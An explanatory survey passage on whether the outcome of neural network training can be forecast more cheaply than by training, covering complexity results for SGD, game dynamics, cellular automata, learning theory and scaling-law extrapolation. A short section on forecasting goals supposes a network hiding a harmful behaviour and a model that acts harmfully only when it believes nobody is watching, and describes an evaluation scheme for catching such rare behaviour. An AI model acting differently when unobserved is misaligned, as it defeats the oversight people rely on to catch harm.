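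The extra difficulty comes from the number of passes. A memory of $n$ bits can pass through $2^n$ different states before it has to repeat one, so cycling over a polynomial-size list of examples can produce an exponentially long computation. If we allow only a polynomial number of passes, the problem is P-complete, as in the previous section.

However, given unlimited time, a computer can find the answer with polynomial memory if the weights have a polynomial number of digits, as they do in these constructions. It simulates the training and stores only the current weights and a count of the passes. The weights have at most exponentially many possible settings, so the counter needs only polynomially many bits. Once the count exceeds the number of settings, the run must be repeating itself, so an event that has not happened by then never will. With this restriction on the weights, the problem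 is PSPACE-complete.

Predicting the outcome of a run may take less time than the run itself, even though the problem is PSPACE-hard. If a run takes $2^n$ passes, a method that predicts its outcome in $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps would be compatible with everything theorists believe about PSPACE. The result also has little bearing on the first hundred passes, which one can carry out directly.

### Near the optimum, but hard to predict in detail

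An SVM's loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck, and standard methods can find the best weights $w^*$ for the whole list in polynomial time. Chatziafratis and colleagues argue that the weights approach $w^*$, both in distance and in loss. Viewed coarsely, gradient descent is "nearly converging", but its exact position encodes an arbitrary computation. One can therefore predict the broad outcome of training without being able to predict whether a particular weight will ever be positive.

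How close the weights are depends on the scale. To adapt the construction to another fixed step size $\eta$, Chatziafratis and colleagues divide every input by $\sqrt\eta$, which multiplies every weight by $\sqrt\eta$. With $\eta=0.0001$, true and false become $+0.01$ and $-0.01$. Without the penalty, no weight in any gadget exceeds 0.0325 in magnitude, so we can predict every weight to within a few hundredths, however long training continues. But the inputs are 100 times larger, so the weighted sums vary as much as before.

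Closeness in loss is harder to justify. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, the average loss exceeds that of any fixed choice of weights by at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the fixed ones and $G$ is the length of the longest gradient. The first term vanishes in a long run. The second is normally small if the step size is small, but here the gradients grow in proportion to $1/\sqrt\eta$, so $\eta G^2$ never shrinks. In the version without a penalty, the gadgets in fact have a higher average loss than weights fixed at zero, whose loss is exactly 1 on every example. The gadgets move bits around without improving the fit.

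A shrinking step size, such as $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, would restore the guarantee for ordinary data. But each pass would then use smaller steps than the last, and a fixed list of examples could not be scaled to match every pass. For such schedules, Chatziafratis and colleagues prove only P-completeness, for a single pass. The PSPACE result therefore covers fixed step sizes, for which the standard theory does not guarantee convergence to $w^*$.

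$w^*$ is still easy to find, and the position of the weights at a given moment can still be hard to predict, but the hard questions can concern more than small details. With slight changes to the construction, they include whether the length of the weight vector ever exceeds a threshold and whether training ever reaches weights that a complete pass leaves unchanged. Even the first weight matters to a user, because it alone determines how the SVM classifies an input that is zero except in the first position.

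Outcomes that settle can also be hard to predict, at least in systems unrelated to learning. *One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow* (2026) considers one fixed polynomial rule that repeatedly updates a handful of numbers. In every hard instance, the output is guaranteed to stay within $1/4$ of either 0 or 1 from some step onwards. Deciding between the two is still PSPACE-complete if that step number is written in binary and can therefore be exponentially large. This holds even if disturbances affect every step, provided they are exponentially small.

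### Which models and data the result covers

Chatziafratis and colleagues extend the construction to SVMs with a constant term and to penalties with $\lambda$ up to about 0.29. The penalty multiplies every weight by $1-\lambda$ at each step, so the values representing true and false are no longer fixed. But the designer knows how many examples follow each write and can adjust the later examples to match, though this requires more digits. With $\lambda=0.01$, a weight that no example updates during a pass of 15,000 steps shrinks by a factor of about $10^{65}$.

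The result also holds for ReLU networks with squared loss, even with a single hidden unit. An example doesn't change a ReLU unit's weights if the unit's total input is negative, which gives the same kind of "if" statement as the hinge loss. For a unit without an output weight, the loss is $(y-\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x))^2$, and the reset gadget again has two examples. The first has the entry 1 and label 0, and it moves a weight of $+1$ to $-1$ but leaves $-1$ unchanged. The second has the entry $-1$ and label $\tfrac12$, and it moves $-1$ to 0. Adding a trainable output weight makes the gadgets much longer, because extra examples have to return that weight to 1 after every update. The printed theorems start all weights at zero, but the gadgets for these networks require one extra input weight, and the output weight if there is one, to start at 1.

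This result does not appear to apply to linear least squares. As with the one-weight network in the previous section, successive updates combine into a single update of the same form, here a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. No update of that form computes NAND, because its outputs for (true, true) and (false, false) must have the same sum as its outputs for the two mixed cases. For NAND, the first sum is $-1+1=0$ and the second is $1+1=2$.

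Combining the updates also gives a fast way to predict the result of training. Multiplying the matrices for all the examples gives a single matrix for a complete pass, which can then be raised to the required power by repeated squaring. With 1,000 examples and $2^{100}$ passes, this takes about 1,100 matrix multiplications, though the computer has to round the entries along the way. Chatziafratis and colleagues point out that the method works for any model whose loss is quadratic in its weights.

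For the models the result covers, someone has to choose both the examples and their order. Many practitioners go through their data in a fixed order, and the theorem covers that form of SGD. But the gadgets stop working if the order changes. Reversing the two examples in the SVM's reset gadget, for instance, changes a weight of $-1$ to $-2$ instead of 0. Full-batch training ignores order, so the construction does not apply to it.

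The examples also contradict each other. The reset gadget contains inputs of $-2$ and $+1$ in the same position, both with label $+1$, and no weights can classify both correctly. Cyclic training can be much more predictable on data without such conflicts. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025) studies a linear classifier trained on several tasks in a repeating cycle. If some weight vector classifies the data of all the tasks correctly, gradient descent eventually finds one from any starting point, though its path may still be complicated.

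### Learning in games can be undecidable

The limit on prediction is even stronger for some learning rules in games. In replicator dynamics, a standard model in evolutionary game theory, $x_i$ is the share of the time that a player uses action $i$, and $A$ is the matrix of payoffs. Each share grows or shrinks according to how much better its action does than the average:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\big((Ax)_i-x^{\top}Ax\big).$$

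*Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (2021) showed that this rule can approximate essentially any dynamical system, including the chaotic Lorenz equations. *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) then constructed a game in which the rule simulates a universal computer. Deciding whether play will ever enter a given region, such as the neighbourhood of an equilibrium, would therefore require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which no algorithm can do in general. The game is enormous, with up to about $10^{17}$ actions by the paper's bound.

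This goes beyond PSPACE because the shares are real numbers, whose unlimited digits can serve as unlimited memory. If a computer stored each share with a fixed number of digits, the dynamics would have finitely many states, and one could always find the answer by running them until a state repeated. The result also concerns continuous time. For multiplicative weights, the step-by-step version of the rule, Andrade and colleagues could simulate only programs with a known limit on running time, because their error bound grows exponentially with the number of steps.

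As with the SVM, there is a guarantee about the average even though the path is unpredictable. In any game, a player who follows replicator dynamics over time does almost as well on average as if they had always played the best single action. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) describes a different, simple rule that always leads to an equilibrium, but computing even one of its steps is as hard as finding the equilibrium directly.

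### Finding a stationary point is a different problem

*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) proves a better-known hardness result. It concerns finding any point where gradient descent would stop, not predicting the outcome of a particular run. In a bounded region, gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero or where the boundary blocks further improvement. Such a point always exists and is easy to check, so finding one cannot be NP-hard unless NP = co-NP, which few theorists expect.

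"The Complexity of Gradient Descent" proves that finding a point where gradient descent can stop is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, even for functions of two variables on a square. PLS contains problems that can be solved by making local improvements until none is left, and PPAD contains problems whose solutions exist for the same reason as fixed points of continuous functions. A fast method for the intersection would be surprising because, given an instance of one of the hardest problems from each class, it would always solve at least one of the two.

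Fearnley and colleagues use linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints, to explain the difference from the PSPACE result. The simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programming, can also encode arbitrary polynomial-memory computations in its path. Other algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the solution is easy to find even though the simplex path is hard to predict. The same is true of the SVM. A fast way to find some stationary point would not reveal which one a given run reaches.

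The hardness result holds only at extreme precision. At moderate precision, gradient descent itself solves the problem in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Discover Limits of Major Research Algorithm* explains that doubling the precision might quadruple the running time, which is usually acceptable in machine learning. At that rate, 100 binary digits of precision would take on the order of $10^{60}$ steps.

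Later work found the same hardness in simpler functions. *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs* (2023) proves it for quadratic functions of many variables, each between 0 and 1. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis (2026), in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients*, show that the problem stays hard even if all coefficients are small whole numbers. They replace very small coefficients with chains of extra variables that repeatedly halve a value, so the solution still contains exponentially small numbers.

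The result now covers the triplet loss, which is used in practice to train models to represent similar items by nearby points. It compares an item with one that should be closer and one that should be farther away. Yan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning*, prove that finding a stationary point of this loss is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD ∩ PLS. They also show, without any unproved assumption, that gradient methods take exponentially many steps to reach a stationary point on some data sets.

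## Does worst-case hardness make ordinary training unpredictable?

In the hard-to-predict training runs described so far, someone designed the network, the examples or their order. A conclusion about ordinary training needs a further argument:

1. SGD can carry out any efficient learning algorithm.
2. Some efficient computations have no shortcut, so nobody can obtain the result much faster than by doing the computation.
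3. Therefore no theory can forecast what SGD will learn more cheaply than by training.

This argument is a reconstruction. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have good reason to care about it, but none seems to have based it on Abbe and Sandon's theorem. The most similar argument is in an essay, *The limited upside of interpretability*, which starts by contrasting astronomy with ecology. An astronomical model can give the Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through the years in between, but many ecological systems have no such shortcut.

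Agarwal (2026) also reasons from worst cases in *No Certificate for Alignment*, but about checking a system rather than forecasting its training. Deciding whether a feedforward network has a given alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard. For systems that can run any program, the question is undecidable by Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute.

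### From the hardest run to the typical one

The first two statements are true, with the qualifications in earlier sections. The conclusion follows from them only if a theory has to be right about every possible run, including runs of networks that emulate other learning algorithms. A theory of ordinary runs doesn't have to cover those networks.

A problem can be hard in the worst case but nearly always easy. For example, it is NP-hard to decide whether a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. But suppose the graph has 1,000 vertices and each pair is joined with probability one half. Four vertices that are all joined to one another need four colours, and any 20 vertices contain about 76 such groups on average. Checking 20 vertices therefore nearly always shows that three colours are not enough.

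In the time hierarchy argument, the training run that a fast predictor gets wrong contains a copy of that predictor and does the opposite of its prediction. Nobody would build such a network by accident. P-completeness also concerns methods that handle every network. A predictor that was right about 99 of every 100 ordinary runs would therefore contradict neither result.

Typical instances can be hard too. Encryption depends on this, since a cipher is useless if an attacker can work out most of its keys. We can't tell from worst-case theorems whether ordinary training is usually easy to predict, as random graphs are usually easy to colour, or hard to predict, as ciphers are hard to break.

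### Networks that nobody designed

The theorem behind the first step does not apply to standard networks, and fully connected ones are not universal if noisy parities are as hard to learn as cryptographers believe.

Knowing the limits on what a network can learn often lets us predict how training will turn out. For example, if the target is the parity of 50 out of 100 uniformly random bits, and training uses slightly noisy population gradients, we can predict without any training that a standard network will stay at about 50% accuracy, because the function is hard to learn this way.

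Abbe and Sandon conjecture a much broader forecast of this kind. Take a target function $h$ and draw a random network $G$ with Gaussian weights, before any training. Let $f_G$ be the function it computes, and measure how well it correlates with the target on average:

$$\mathrm{Pred}=\mathbb E_G\Big[\big(\mathbb E_X\,h(X)\,f_G(X)\big)^2\Big].$$

They conjecture that if this quantity shrinks faster than any polynomial as the input length grows, neither gradient descent nor SGD will learn $h$ in a polynomial number of steps, even without added noise. For a single untrained unit with 101 inputs that outputs 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, the quantity is about 0.0016 if the target is one of the input bits and below $10^{-10}$ if the target is the parity of all 101 bits. Anyone can estimate it with little compute by running untrained networks on sample inputs. If the conjecture is true,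 these estimates can help predict when training will fail, but not when it will succeed.

However, a model can be too weak to learn everything and still be hard to predict. The linear classifier trained cyclically was one such model, because its training examples encoded the program. So besides excluding designed networks, we have to consider where the data come from.

### Data that nobody designed

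Natural data are not guaranteed to be easy to learn, but nobody chose them to encode a computation. Furman and colleagues study how practical targets differ from worst-case ones, using a model simple enough to analyse.

Their model, a tree tensor network, passes small vectors up a tree. Each node combines its children's vectors using a trainable map that is linear in each vector separately, just as the product $xy$ is linear in $x$ and in $y$. If $(1,0)$ stands for the bit 0 and $(0,1)$ for the bit 1, a node with two children can act as any two-input logic gate. The network can therefore compute any logical formula that uses each input at most once, including every parity. So, as with ReLU networks, gradient descent on population averages cannot learn everything this network can compute.

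One hard-to-learn family of functions makes the whole class containing it hard in the worst case. As Furman and colleagues point out, most functions in the class may still be easy to learn.

Furman and colleagues prove that, at least under one condition, training on the hard targets does not get stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small change makes the loss worse. The condition is that the weights are minimum-norm, meaning that no other weights with the same outputs have a smaller sum of squares. For every target the network can represent, every minimum-norm local minimum has zero loss. If training starts at a minimum-norm point and takes infinitely small steps, every point it reaches is also minimum-norm. Even without the condition, some path always leads to a lower loss without the loss first rising. They checked the main theorem with the proof assistant Lean.

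So the loss surface has no traps for easy targets and none for parities either. What can slow training down is a very flat saddle, a point where the gradient is zero and the loss falls in some directions, but only very slowly. For the parity of all $n$ bits, such a point occurs where every entry in every node equals $\tfrac12$. The network then gives each of the two possible answers the value $\tfrac12$, whatever the input. Within a small distance $r$ of this point, the loss can fall by at most

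$$C\,r^{\,n/2+1}$$

for some constant $C$. At $r=0.1$, the power of $r$ is $10^{-5}$ for 8 bits and $10^{-33}$ for 64 bits.

The absence of bad local minima therefore does not help predict whether training will learn a target quickly or never learn it. Flatness might help, but Furman and colleagues analyse only one saddle and do not prove that training comes near it. Their theorem about minima also requires a squared loss, a tree-shaped network and a target the network can represent exactly. Without these conditions, bad minima can exist. Nobody has yet identified the property that makes practical targets easy to learn.

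Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list regularities in many kinds of natural data that might make ordinary training more predictable than the worst case. In most languages, for example, a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank, and the strength of fine detail in images and sounds follows a similar law. They also cite evidence that the outcome of ordinary training often depends little on the details. Image generators with quite different architectures, trained on the same pictures, produce nearly identical images from the same random noise.

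An emulated program has no such tolerance. If one AND gate becomes an OR gate, the final output may change completely. The agreement between image generators therefore suggests that their training does not depend on a long, delicate computation, but it is evidence only about typical outputs. Researchers also report that the internal representations of different networks become more alike as the networks grow, though Simon and colleagues caution that this finding depends heavily on the measure of similarity used.

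### Coarse questions about irreducible systems

Even a run that does contain a long computation may be predictable in some respects. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea of computational irreducibility in the 1980s. As he explains in *Can AI Solve Science?*, a process is irreducible if predicting what it will do takes about as much computation as the process itself. He expects most complex-looking processes to be irreducible because he thinks they are all equally sophisticated as computations, which is an unproven hypothesis. He adds that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, aspects of its behaviour that we can predict with limited effort, and that science mostly studies these pockets.

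The standard examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its value at each step depends only on the previous values of itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are $2^8=256$ rules. One of them, rule 110, can run any program if the starting row encodes it. A general method for predicting rule 110 in detail would therefore have to predict what every computer program does.

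Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to find simpler descriptions of all 256 rules. They used the following procedure:

1. Divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells.
2. Choose a summary that gives each block a single symbol and discards some of the detail.
3. Check whether the summaries of three neighbouring blocks always determine the summary of the middle block $N$ steps later.

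If the check succeeds, the summaries follow their own coarse rule. One can then summarise the starting row and run that rule instead of the original.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours read 111, 100 or 001, and otherwise becomes 0. Checking every combination shows that three adjacent 1s can arise only from five adjacent 1s. We can summarise each block of three cells as 1 if it reads 111 and as 0 otherwise. The summaries then follow rule 128, one of the simplest rules, under which a block's summary will be 1 three steps later only if it and both neighbouring blocks are 1 now.

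The coarse rule makes some long-range forecasts trivial. A solid stretch of 3,000 ones loses one cell from each end at every step, so it is gone after 1,500 steps, whatever surrounds it. No new stretch of three or more ones can form outside it. But a small change to the starting row can affect more and more individual cells over time.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110. But the fully predictable description of rule 110 contains very little information. It concerns only the pattern 01010, which the rule cannot produce, so any copy in the starting row disappears after one step and never returns. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they concede that this example is trivial and give a better one, a 14-symbol automaton designed by Albert and Culik that can also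 run any program. After they filled in the unspecified parts of its rule with "no change", they could summarize each pair of cells with one of four symbols, and this summary never changed. It tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything else.

Such summaries exist surprisingly often. With blocks of two cells and two-symbol summaries, the procedure worked for about a third of the 256 rules. For randomly chosen rules with four symbols, it worked about once in 16 million attempts. Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute the difference to simplicity, because the behaviour of a large block follows from a very short rule and so is far from random. They expect nearly every automaton to have a coarse description at a large enough scale, but their statistical evidence comes from counting patterns that can never recur, which is the trivial kind of summary.

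They also failed with 16 rules, including rule 30, and do not know whether larger blocks would help. No one has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. The examples show that a system able to run any program can have predictable large-scale features, but not that those features will be the interesting ones.

### Which questions about training are coarse?

The emulating network also has predictable features. In Abbe and Sandon's noise-free construction, accuracy stays at about 50% until the network stops guessing labels, then rises to that of the algorithm it emulates. Anyone who knows that algorithm's accuracy can therefore predict the whole learning curve, but they generally have to carry out the computation to know which bits the memory weights hold.

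For ordinary networks, the nearest thing to a coarse-grained rule comes from Cohen and colleagues (2025), whose work Simon and colleagues describe. In full-batch training, the weights tend to oscillate across steep directions of the loss surface. On realistic networks, the path with these oscillations averaged out closely follows a smooth flow that lowers the loss and avoids sharply curved regions. This flow is much easier to reason about than the original steps, but it may not take less computation, because one still has to follow it from start to finish.

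A question with a short answer is not necessarily coarse. Predicting whether a trained network's output on one particular input is positive is P-complete, even though the answer is one bit. A forecast is easy in the way that rule 146 is easy only if the answer doesn't depend on details the summary leaves out. An average over millions of inputs often meets this condition because errors on individual inputs largely cancel, but a yes-or-no question about what a model will do in one situation may not.

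Wolfram's experiments with neural networks illustrate the difference. He trained a network of about 800,000 weights to continue the patterns of a cellular automaton, using 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. The network usually predicted the simple regions correctly. In the complicated regions, its predictions were often roughly right but wrong in detail, and more training brought only modest gains. This network may just have been a poor predictor, so the result does not rule out a shortcut.

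### Finding the learned function without following the run

Sometimes a forecaster can work out the result of training from the data, without simulating the training. Barak and colleagues found that standard networks learn sparse parities, such as the parity of three bits out of 30. Suppose a network with 100 hidden units learns such a three-bit parity in 10,000 steps, with batches of 32 examples. It has about 3,200 weights, so training takes about six billion arithmetic operations. Gaussian elimination on 50 of the examples identifies the same three bits in about 45,000 operations, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of an ambiguous answer. The forecaster then knows what the trained network will output on every input it labels correctly.

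This forecast works only if we already have reason to believe that training will also find the function behind the data. Gaussian elimination finds a dense parity just as easily, but a standard network trained on the same uniformly random data would still predict no better than chance.

More generally, someone who knows the correct answers can usually predict the output of an accurate network. If the network is right on 99.9% of inputs, their predictions will be right on those inputs too. The correct answers don't show what the network will do on the other 0.1%, where two equally accurate networks may behave quite differently. This method is also least useful for tasks people do not know how to program, which are the tasks they usually train networks on. Human judgement can sometimes replace an algorithm. Most people can say what is in a photograph, so they can predict a good image classifier's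 answer without being able to write down a procedure.

Many researchers who study the internals of neural networks hypothesize that deep learning is a kind of program synthesis, in which training searches for compact algorithms that explain the data. In the best-known example, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 represents them as positions on circles and adds them by combining angles with trigonometric identities. Researchers have also traced how an image classifier combines detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies into a detector for cars. These cases show that training can find structured algorithms, but not that it always does or how gradient descent finds them.

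If the hypothesis is true, it supports both sides of the argument about forecasting. A forecaster could look for a compact program that fits the data and expect training to find something similar. But trying every program takes time that grows exponentially with the program's length, and no algorithm can find the shortest one in general. For complicated tasks, gradient descent may need less compute than any other known search method. We would then have a good idea of what kind of program a network will learn, but no quicker way than training to find out which one.

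### Networks that learn to learn

A sceptic about forecasting could also use the program synthesis view to argue that universality still matters. A standard network does not start out with a learning algorithm built in, but training might produce one. Language models already pick up new patterns from their prompts while their weights stay fixed. They do this partly through circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. A sufficiently capable model could similarly acquire more general learning procedures during training, and its behaviour would then depend on what it learns with them afterwards.

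This makes a complete forecast of behaviour harder, though it concerns the use of a model more than its training. Running a trained model takes comparatively little computation. If training used ten trillion tokens, processing a 10,000-token prompt takes roughly a three-billionth of the training computation. The main difficulty is predicting, before training, which learning procedure will emerge. Abbe and Sandon's theorem does not help with this, because it guarantees that SGD will preserve and run a procedure that a designer has supplied but does not show that SGD would produce one without a designer.

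### Is a predictive theory of deep learning possible?

Wolfram doubts that machine learning will ever have a general theory. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he replaces neural networks with grids in which every cell follows one of two simple rules. He trains them by changing the rule in one random cell at a time and keeping any change that does not make the result worse. After 50,000 such changes, one grid computed a simple step-like function fairly well. The patterns inside the trained grids look complicated, and he found no recognisable mechanism in them. He concludes that training picks out irreducible computations that happen to give the right results, rather than building understandable mechanisms.

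His evidence for irreducibility is mainly that the patterns look complicated, but rule 146 shows that a complicated pattern can follow simple laws at a larger scale. The grids are also small, and random mutation is a different procedure from SGD. He also observes that different sequences of mutations lead to grids that look quite unlike one another, yet almost all of them compute the intended function accurately, so the outcome is predictable even though the details vary from run to run.

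Wolfram accepts that large systems have regularities, such as smooth training curves, but he doubts that we can learn from them how the network processes information, which is what we care about. This objection is stronger than irreducibility alone, because it applies even if forecasts of these regularities succeed.

Simon and colleagues start from similar facts but reach the opposite conclusion about theory. Researchers know a neural network's exact update rule and can record every weight and gradient, so the obstacle is complexity. Irreducibility also concerns systems whose rules are completely known. But Simon and colleagues expect simple laws to underlie the complexity, as they do in a gas made of countless moving molecules. The theory they hope for, which they call "learning mechanics", would predict aggregate quantities, such as the average loss, and aim for accuracy in typical cases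 instead of guarantees in the worst case.

Such a theory does not conflict with the universality theorem. Simon and colleagues even say that they expect it to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special systems, which would include the emulating network. They also answer five objections to their programme:

- Decades of work have not produced a theory.
- Language models are too complicated for one.
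- Only high-level behaviour matters.
- What we need is a theory of data.
- AI will understand itself before we do.

None of these comes from computational complexity, although one of the authors, Enric Boix-Adserà, helped to prove the limits on standard networks described earlier.

Critics of learning mechanics have not raised the complexity objection either. They mainly complain that the theory has had little practical use so far. It has mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew, and its best-known application, rules for adjusting the learning rate and similar settings as networks grow, can also be derived from much simpler models. They also note that its scope does not include identifying the algorithm a particular network has learned. Some think it still needs a theory of natural data.

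Nobody has proved that ordinary training is easy to predict. A proof would need a mathematical definition of ordinary data, which doesn't exist. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their open problems. They also acknowledge that no existing theory can derive from first principles, across realistic settings, how fast the loss falls as models and data sets grow. But the lack of a proof isn't evidence that forecasting is impossible. Nobody has proved that typical runs are hard to predict either, so for now the answer depends on how well actual forecasts perform.

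Predictability is also a matter of degree. Wolfram's concept divides processes into reducible and irreducible ones, but a forecaster wants to know how accurate a prediction is and how much computation it needs. A method that predicted a model's main abilities using a hundredth of the training computation would be extremely valuable, even if no method could do so with a millionth.

### Forecasting a model's goals

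Developers try to give a model the right goals mainly by choosing its training data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment therefore requires a deep understanding of how data shapes a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. If that understanding were impossible, developers would have to wait until after training to find out what goals a model had learned.

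Universality does mean that no general method for forecasting a model's goals can always be both fast and correct. Suppose a designer builds an emulating network that contains two complete sets of behaviours, one helpful and one harmful, and a memory bit that selects between them. During training, the network carries out a long computation and stores the result in that bit. To forecast the model's behaviour, a general method would have to know the result of this computation for every such network. This limit matters if we want a guarantee against a developer who deliberately hides the outcome.

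Even in this example, the goal is hard to determine only until training ends. After that, the sign of one weight shows which behaviour the model will follow. A finished model can therefore still be possible to inspect even if its training was hard to predict, though ordinary models are harder to inspect because nobody knows which weights to look at.

For ordinary models, the argument from universality gives no reason to think that goals are either predictable or unpredictable. Simon and colleagues compare the study of neural networks to physics, biology and psychology. They place learning mechanics at the level of physics and a model's goals at the level of psychology, which they describe as the two levels farthest apart. A theory of learning mechanics could therefore achieve everything they want from it without letting us predict what a model will try to do.

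How easily we can detect or predict a goal's effects depends largely on how often it affects behaviour. If a model flatters its users in one conversation out of ten, 100 random conversations will almost certainly reveal it. The flattery is also likely to show up in averages, which a coarse theory might forecast. But suppose a model behaves harmfully on only one input in a billion, perhaps when it has strong evidence that nobody is watching. A million random tests would miss the behaviour 99.9% of the time, and its effect on the average loss would be far too small to notice.

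The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* addresses this second kind of behaviour. It describes a scheme in which an AI system judges whether a model's outputs are catastrophic, a search looks for inputs that lead to such outputs, and the model is trained to avoid them. The centre considers this a good starting point but not a complete plan, and it wants methods that reveal more about a model than running it on sampled inputs does. A forecast made before training would face the same problem with even less information, and could predict the model's loss to many decimal places while missing a goal that affects its behaviour on only one in a billion inputs.

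## How good are forecasts that cost less than training?

Researchers can forecast some results of training with less compute than the run itself takes. Their forecasts are most accurate for average quantities such as the loss. They can also forecast individual outputs accurately, but only for small changes to a completed run. Forecasts of unwanted behaviour from the training data alone are better than chance but far from reliable.

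### Learning curves from data statistics

For a few simple learning methods, such as kernel ridge regression, we can use theory to forecast the result without any training. In kernel ridge regression, a kernel $K(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are, and the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. The method matters for deep learning because certain infinitely wide networks make the same predictions when trained by gradient descent.

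Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, forecast the learning curve of kernel regression, which is the error on new inputs for each number of training examples. They need only the covariance matrix, which records how the input coordinates vary together, and a breakdown of the target function into polynomials. Earlier approaches also needed the kernel matrix, which compares every training example with every other and has 2.5 billion entries for 50,000 images.

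Karkada and colleagues replace that matrix with a formula for how strongly the kernel favours each polynomial. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance of the data along the $i$-th of a set of uncorrelated directions. A polynomial whose leading term has degree $\alpha_i$ in direction $i$ has a strength of approximately

$$\lambda_\alpha=c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i},$$

where $c_{|\alpha|}$ depends only on the kernel, the typical size of the inputs and the total degree $|\alpha|$. The greater the strength, the fewer examples the learner needs. Suppose that $c$ falls tenfold with each degree and that the data vary in two directions, with variances 1 and 0.25:

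| Leading term | Strength, relative to a constant function |
|---|---|
| $z_1$ | $0.1\times1=0.1$ |
| $z_2$ | $0.1\times0.25=0.025$ |
| $z_1^2$ | $0.01\times1=0.01$ |
| $z_1z_2$ | $0.01\times1\times0.25=0.0025$ |

The learner therefore picks up a linear trend in the first direction long before it picks up the product of the two directions.

The forecasts closely matched the measured errors on several sets of real images. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, they predicted both the rate of improvement and the number of examples needed. The formula is exact only for normally distributed data and in the limit of a very wide kernel. It fails for narrow kernels, and it is less accurate for handwritten digits and tabular data than for complex photographs, whose coordinates are closer to normally distributed.

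Karkada and colleagues also trained ordinary three-layer ReLU networks on single polynomials. The time needed to reach a squared error of 0.1 was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, so in the example above, $z_1z_2$ would take about six times as long as $z_1$. This relationship does forecast the training time of ordinary networks, but for targets the researchers chose. As the forum post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* notes, a network that behaves exactly like kernel regression learns no features of its own, whereas practical networks do.

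### Extrapolating from smaller or shorter runs

For large language models, developers mostly rely on scaling laws, which they fit to the results of smaller runs. A common form for the loss of a model with $N$ weights is

$$L(N)=L_\infty+A\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Suppose models with 10 million, 100 million and one billion weights reach losses of 4.0, 3.2 and 2.8. The second improvement is half the first, so the next tenfold increase should lower the loss by another 0.2, to 2.6. The fitted curve has an exponent $\alpha$ of about 0.30 and never falls below 2.4. If data grows in proportion to model size, training compute grows with the square of the number of weights, so the three small runs together use about 1% as much compute as the run with ten billion weights.

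Such a fit is sensitive to small errors. If the middle loss were 3.25 instead of 3.20, the forecast would fall to 2.53 and the lower limit to about 2.1. Developers therefore use many more than three runs, but the extrapolation still assumes that the same law holds at the larger size.

Small runs can also forecast the best learning rate for a large one. This rate normally changes as a network's layers get wider. Greg Yang used the theory of infinitely wide networks to derive scaling rules, called maximal-update parametrisation or μP, which adjust the starting weights and learning rates so that the best settings stay about the same at every width. Later work extended the rules to depth. μP forecasts which settings will work well, but it doesn't predict what the network will learn. If the trial network is 16 times narrower, its hidden layers have 256 times fewer weights, so trying 20 learning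 rates on the same data takes about 8% of the compute of one full run, while the same search at full width would take 20 full runs.

Another approach is to start the run and extrapolate from its early part. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested this on 682 real runs. Each forecaster received the first 20% of a curve and had to predict the rest. Language models also received the run's settings, a description and some of its code. A skill of 0 means no improvement over repeating the last observed value, and 1 means a perfect forecast:

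| Type of run | Best language model | Best method without a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning (mostly rewards) | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Community runs with sparse logs | 0.31 | 0.07 |

A skill of 0.66 means that the typical error is about a third of the error from repeating the last value. Smooth loss curves are therefore fairly predictable, and most of that skill can be achieved without knowing anything about the experiment. Rewards are noisier, and a description of the run helps more in predicting them.

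A predictor's accuracy can also depend on being trained on very similar runs. One predictor that Zhao and colleagues trained on past runs had a skill of 0.79 when the training data included other runs from the same sweep, a set of runs that differ only in a few settings. Without those runs, its skill fell to 0.28.

Failures were particularly hard to predict. When a failure was 2% of the training budget away, the best language models ranked the failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time. With one false alarm allowed per five healthy runs, only one monitor caught at least half of the failures in advance, and it tracked the same quantity that was used to define many of those failures.

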